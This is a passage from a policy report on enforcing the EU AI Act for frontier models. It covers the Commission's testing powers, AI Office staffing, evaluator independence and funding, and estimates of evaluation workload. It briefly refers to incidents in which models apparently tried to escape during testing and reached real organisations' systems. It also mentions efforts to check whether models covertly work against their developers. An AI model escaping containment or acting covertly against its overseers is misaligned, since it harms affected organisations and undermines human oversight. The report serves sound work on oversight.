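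The July regulation lets the Commission use its other powers, including testing a model, before it opens a formal investigation. It could test OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for compliance if it found the companies' replies insufficient. Its earlier verdict on the documents they volunteered probably does not count as such a finding, because it did not obtain those documents under Article 91. Testing could show how readily a model tries to escape, but the Commission also needs the companies' records and access to their staff to learn what precautions they took.

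### Does the power cover models still in testing?

The incidents happened during testing, and Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers disagree about whether the exclusion puts the incidents outside the Commission's powers. The answer also affects whether the AI Office can test a model before its release.

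Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel described the Act to Soares as "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing something on the market. On the narrow reading, this means a model still in the laboratory is not yet a product, so the AI Office has no obligations to enforce and nothing to evaluate. According to Constantin, some lawyers take this view of the summer incidents. Gori says only that there is no clear consensus.

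The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the main training run until retirement. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also believes that the Commission has the powers it needs. But the last power he listed, to restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market", does not settle what happens before a model is placed on the market.

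The exception for real-world testing helps the Commission, but perhaps not much. The hacked organisations were real, but the exception seems to be meant for planned trials outside the laboratory. Anthropic's tests, at least, were supposed to keep its models away from real systems. A court would have to decide whether a test that accidentally reaches real systems counts as testing in real-world conditions.

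The Commission's case is strongest when the developer later releases the model. Article 55 then requires the developer to have assessed the model's risks, and an escape during testing is obvious evidence of risk. The case is much weaker for an experimental model that the company never releases. The Code's signatories agree to assess risks during training, but this does not make the case stronger, because a voluntary code cannot extend the law's scope.

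Under the narrow reading, the Commission can test a model only after release, and the only independent testing that EU rules call for before release is done by the evaluators whom developers hire under the Code. The broad reading would let the AI Office find a dangerous ability while the developer still has time to deal with it. The power to keep a model off the market through interim measures suggests that the Commission expects to act before release in some cases. But the Act takes precedence over the Commission's own regulation, so only the EU's courts can settle which reading is right. The planned investigations may give them their first opportunity to do so.

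### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, adding that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the evaluation unit in July.

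The unit's forty people could run several evaluations a year if they had little else to do. If each evaluation took five people two months, ten evaluations would take 100 person-months, about a fifth of the unit's working year. But the unit also has to read replies from more than 30 companies, as well as Model Reports and their six-monthly updates, and it may soon have to run two formal investigations of companies with large legal teams. An investigation into loss of control would probably need many of the same specialists as an evaluation.

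The wider AI Office has also taken on other work. The Commission now enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules for AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and for AI within the largest online platforms and search engines, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Christoph warned in May that these tasks would worsen the office's staff shortage, and cited a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the present safety unit.

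The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, whose job includes testing models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission department that the AI Office belongs to, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. With this help, the safety unit can probably evaluate a few models that worry it. Testing every major release would take far more people than it has, and many of them would have to come from outside.

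## Who can do the evaluating, and how much work there is

Developers need outside evaluators to comply with the Code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to test models on its behalf. Both would probably turn to the same small group of specialists. But the two roles have different independence requirements, and an evaluator can meet those for one role and struggle to meet those for the other.

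### Two tests of independence

Under the Code, an evaluator must be independent of the signatory whose model it evaluates, but it may have ties to other developers. In their glossary, Samwald and colleagues define an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, and contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect that freedom.

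The Commission's test is wider. An expert who tests a model under Article 92 must be independent of every company that provides AI models or systems. Article 3 of the European Commission's July 2026 regulation lists what the Commission must take into account:

- any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider;
- any contract with the developer under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months;
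- any earlier appointment to evaluate models for the Commission.

None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, because the Commission only has to weigh them. The regulation does not specify whether earlier work for the Commission counts for or against an expert. Presumably it counts against them, since someone who depends on income from Commission contracts has a reason to please it, but the work is also good experience.

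Each expert must declare any interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. The developer can object to the choice of expert, and the Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. This high standard should make it hard for a developer to stall an evaluation by objecting. In its April comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) asked for stronger criteria on both independence and competence. The final text contains little on competence, which the Commission can define each time it invites experts to apply.

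A recent case shows how the two tests differ. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would assess OpenAI from the inside. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Under the Code's definition, Anthropic's stake would not stop Goodfire from testing an OpenAI model. The Commission would have to weigh the stake, if Anthropic still holds it, before appointing Goodfire to test the same model. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

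### Whether an evaluator paid by developers can pass both

The Code forbids evaluators from depending financially on a developer, but it does not forbid developers from paying them. The natural reading is that an evaluator is dependent if it could not afford to lose the developer as a client. An evaluator that gets 5 percent of its income from a developer would probably pass and one that gets 60 percent would probably fail, but the Code sets no threshold.

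An evaluator can reduce its dependence on each client by having more of them. If ten developers each provide a tenth of its income, it can risk displeasing any one of them. Having many clients helps an evaluator under the Code but counts against it under the regulation, because the Commission would have ten contracts to weigh when deciding whether to appoint it. The Commission could still appoint it, or the evaluator could turn down developers' money for a year, though few could afford to.

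The Commission's choices for the Scientific Panel suggest that it will be flexible and does not regard working with developers as disqualifying in itself. Panel members must meet the same legal standard of independence from all providers, yet they include Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic, and Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI. They serve as individuals, and the Commission appointed the panel before it adopted the July regulation, so their membership does not prove that their organisations would meet the standard.

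Staff who move between developers and evaluators pose a harder problem. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluation, in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects that people who left the developer last month, or who are about to join it, can truthfully answer no. Tom Cunningham, for example, left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report evaluating OpenAI. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

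These cases show that the ties exist, but they don't show that anyone softened a finding. Former employees know how a developer's systems work, and excluding them all would shrink an already small field, so a waiting period seems a reasonable compromise. The journal PNAS asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months, four times the minimum period in the Commission's regulation. The Code sets no such period and relies on "suitable" conflict-of-interest policies. Apollo Research's policy, for example, is to take staff off any evaluation of a company in which they have a financial interest.

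Neither EU test deals well with an evaluator's hope of future work. Even an evaluator with no current or past contract may worry that the developer will not invite it back if it publishes a harsh report. Bak-Coleman makes the same criticism of AEF-1. Developers would have less of this influence over evaluators if someone else chose or paid them.

### Who should pay

Evaluators are willing to accept developers' money on certain conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, concerns evaluators who work inside a company. It would bar developers from owning or governing an evaluator, having other significant business with it, or tying its pay to its findings. It also calls for funding arrangements that would let evaluators trust that they will not lose income over unwelcome conclusions.

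The condition about other business could disqualify some well-known evaluators. Apollo Research offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and Transluce offers Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave. If a developer bought a large number of licences for either tool, the seller would arguably no longer qualify to evaluate that developer, even if the evaluation itself were free.

Philanthropy is a major source of money for evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that this does not make them independent, because billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluators. Bak-Coleman, whose concern is public trust, asks how people would feel about an environmental watchdog with similar links to BP and Shell, but does not identify any finding that a donor influenced. The warning is still fair, because the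 Code's definition would rarely cover such a tie. The donor is usually neither the developer nor a company connected to it.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* criticises philanthropy for a different reason, calling it "unpredictable and insufficient". It proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. No single developer could then punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. Evaluators might also contract with the fund rather than a developer, which could make it easier for them to pass the Commission's test. But if developers controlled the fund, they could still jointly cut off a critical evaluator, so the fund would need an independent board.

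Public money avoids that problem and suits the Commission's own investigations. It makes less sense for routine tests before release, because taxpayers would pay for part of a company's product development. For those tests, a pooled fund with an independent board looks better than direct fees or donations.

### What evaluators need to know

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk they are testing for, and skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have appropriate information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

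Appendix 3.4 gives three examples of what can count as expertise:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk, which must be peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or working in a related one.

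Any one of these qualifications can be enough, and the list is only indicative, so a capable tester without a degree could also qualify. The team as a whole has to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, but no member needs both. For example, a virologist who has never programmed can work with an engineer.

Security may be a bigger obstacle for small organisations. Under Appendix 4.4, developers must run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or alter the weights of an unreleased model. Evaluators with deep access may have to go through the same checks.

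When the European Commission invited experts in June 2026 to discuss these requirements, it sought experience in areas including red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), white-box evaluations, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. One person rarely has all these skills. An uplift study resembles a clinical trial, with volunteers and a control group, while white-box work involves using code to study a model's internal workings.

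### The AI Office's plan to score evaluators

The discussion took place at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, with experts from 19 organisations. The AI Office presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and on 21 October it published a report on the workshop. As the European Commission summarises them, the criteria closely follow those in the Code. Because a score can reflect degrees of independence, it could help with borderline cases, such as an evaluator that gets a fifth of its income from one developer.

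Participants generally liked the proposal but raised concerns. They suggested clarifying how the scoring would work and what criteria would apply to financial and management independence, which are also among the least precise parts of the Code's definition.

The report is not binding. It gives the AI Office's current views, which may change as the field develops. Developers still have good reason to follow it, since they must explain their choice of evaluators to the same office in their Model Reports.

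A good score might not help an evaluator get work from the Commission. According to the June invitation, the workshop would not cover the requirements for the Scientific Panel or for experts the Commission appoints. An organisation that wanted to work for both developers and the Commission might therefore have to prove its independence twice, by different standards.

The scoring system could develop into something like the accreditation scheme that the think tank interface has called for. Accreditation could also make developers more confident that evaluators will protect their secrets. The European Commission is already asking whether evaluators who work inside companies should have public tiers of qualification, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should award them. Its January 2027 workshop may also discuss cooling-off periods, rotation of individual evaluators, and how to credit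 people for work done under confidentiality agreements. If confidential work counted heavily, newcomers with only public work to show would be at a disadvantage.

### Who does the work

Evaluation organisations do most of the hands-on outside testing, and their work is expanding beyond tests of finished models. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo proposes that these evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's claims that its models are not covertly working against it. It warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators get too few resources or companies ignore their findings.

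Apollo Research also plans to assess training runs. Its staff would study intermediate versions of a model, the data and reward signals used to train it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. This work requires people who understand how developers train large models, not just how to write test questions, and many of those people work for the developers.

Outside testing also creates work for developers' own staff. They have to find evaluators, negotiate contracts, check security, set up accounts and helpful-only versions of models, fix technical problems, and write up the results for the AI Office. Much of this is project management, engineering and legal work. A developer has to do some of it even when its search for evaluators fails.

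The AI Office's staff do research as well as supervision. Nine of them and two colleagues from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, wrote *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science* in 2026. The Commission says the collaboration grew out of a workshop the office held in April 2025. This research could help the office judge how much testing a given risk warrants, which the Code mostly leaves open.

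The Scientific Panel is a part-time source of expertise. Most members work in academia, and they serve 24-month terms that the Commission can renew. They do not have to be EU citizens, and the panel includes people from Canada, the United States, Australia and China, with at most three from any one country. The European Commission (2025) specified in its call for members that they serve in a personal capacity and cannot delegate their duties. Suitable applicants who were not selected went on a reserve list.

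The Commission has three ways to appoint experts for an evaluation. It can publish a call for applications, and may keep a list of experts to choose from later. It can hire experts through public procurement. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, without a call, which would be the fastest option in an emergency. A panel member who led a test could find it awkward to advise the AI Office on the results, though.

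The AI Office also has a Network of Evaluators. According to the European Commission, the network grew out of a December 2024 workshop in which more than 70 organisations took part. Organisations joined by giving their consent at that workshop or another in April 2025, so membership does not indicate quality. The network also includes industry and government bodies, some of which could not serve as independent evaluators.

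### How many evaluators the Code requires

As a rough illustration of the workload, suppose that ten developers each release three models a year that are not exempt from outside testing. Outside teams test each model for the Code's four specified risks, with three people working on each risk for 20 business days. That makes 10 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 20 = 7,200 person-days a year, or about 33 full-time jobs at 220 working days per person.

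The four risks and the 20 days come from the Code. The number of releases and the size of the teams are guesses. For the number of developers, the Code's chairs expected their rules to cover about 5 to 15, and perhaps half a dozen current signatories have models above the threshold. Changing only that number gives these results:

| Developers | Person-days a year | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,600 | 16 |
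| 6 | 4,320 | 20 |
| 10 | 7,200 | 33 |
| 15 | 10,800 | 49 |

Even the highest figure is small for a field in which more than 70 organisations have attended an AI Office workshop. This weakens the argument that Europe cannot require outside testing because there are too few evaluators. But each risk needs its own specialists, about eight full-time if there are ten developers, because an expert in hacking cannot replace an expert in biological weapons.

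The work will also be spread unevenly over the year. Each release in the example needs 12 people for four weeks. If six developers released models in the same month, they would need 72 people at once, more than twice the yearly average. Evaluators would have to keep spare staff, and somebody would have to pay them between releases.

Several things could raise the total. A completely new test method can take much longer than 20 days to develop. If new methods, contracts and reports took as much time as the tests, the ten-developer estimate would double to about 65 jobs. Models also need new assessments after significant changes, and some of those assessments would require more outside testing.

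Embedded evaluations would add more work. The AI Evaluator Forum wants each developer to host several evaluation organisations. If ten developers each hosted two teams of three people all year, that would create 60 full-time jobs. Hungary has also proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, as Martino Lena notes, and those teams would need more people with similar skills.

Demand will also grow outside Europe. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits may focus more on companies' procedures than on testing their models, but some of the same organisations are likely to compete for the work.

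Exemptions reduce the total because they apply to one risk at a time. If the average new model needed outside testing for only two of the four risks, the estimate for ten developers would fall from 33 jobs to about 16. Developers and evaluators could also share methods and infrastructure, which the Code encourages. One team's good biology test can be used on several companies' models, as long as no company trains its models on the questions.

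Automation saves time too, mainly on tests that already exist. In its July 2026 guidance, an international network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES, 2026) expects automated evaluations to be among the first that new evaluators run. These evaluations include multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and most measure what a model can do. One person can run thousands of such questions with little effort. Building a new test, recruiting volunteers for an uplift study or working out why a model failed a task takes far more expert time.
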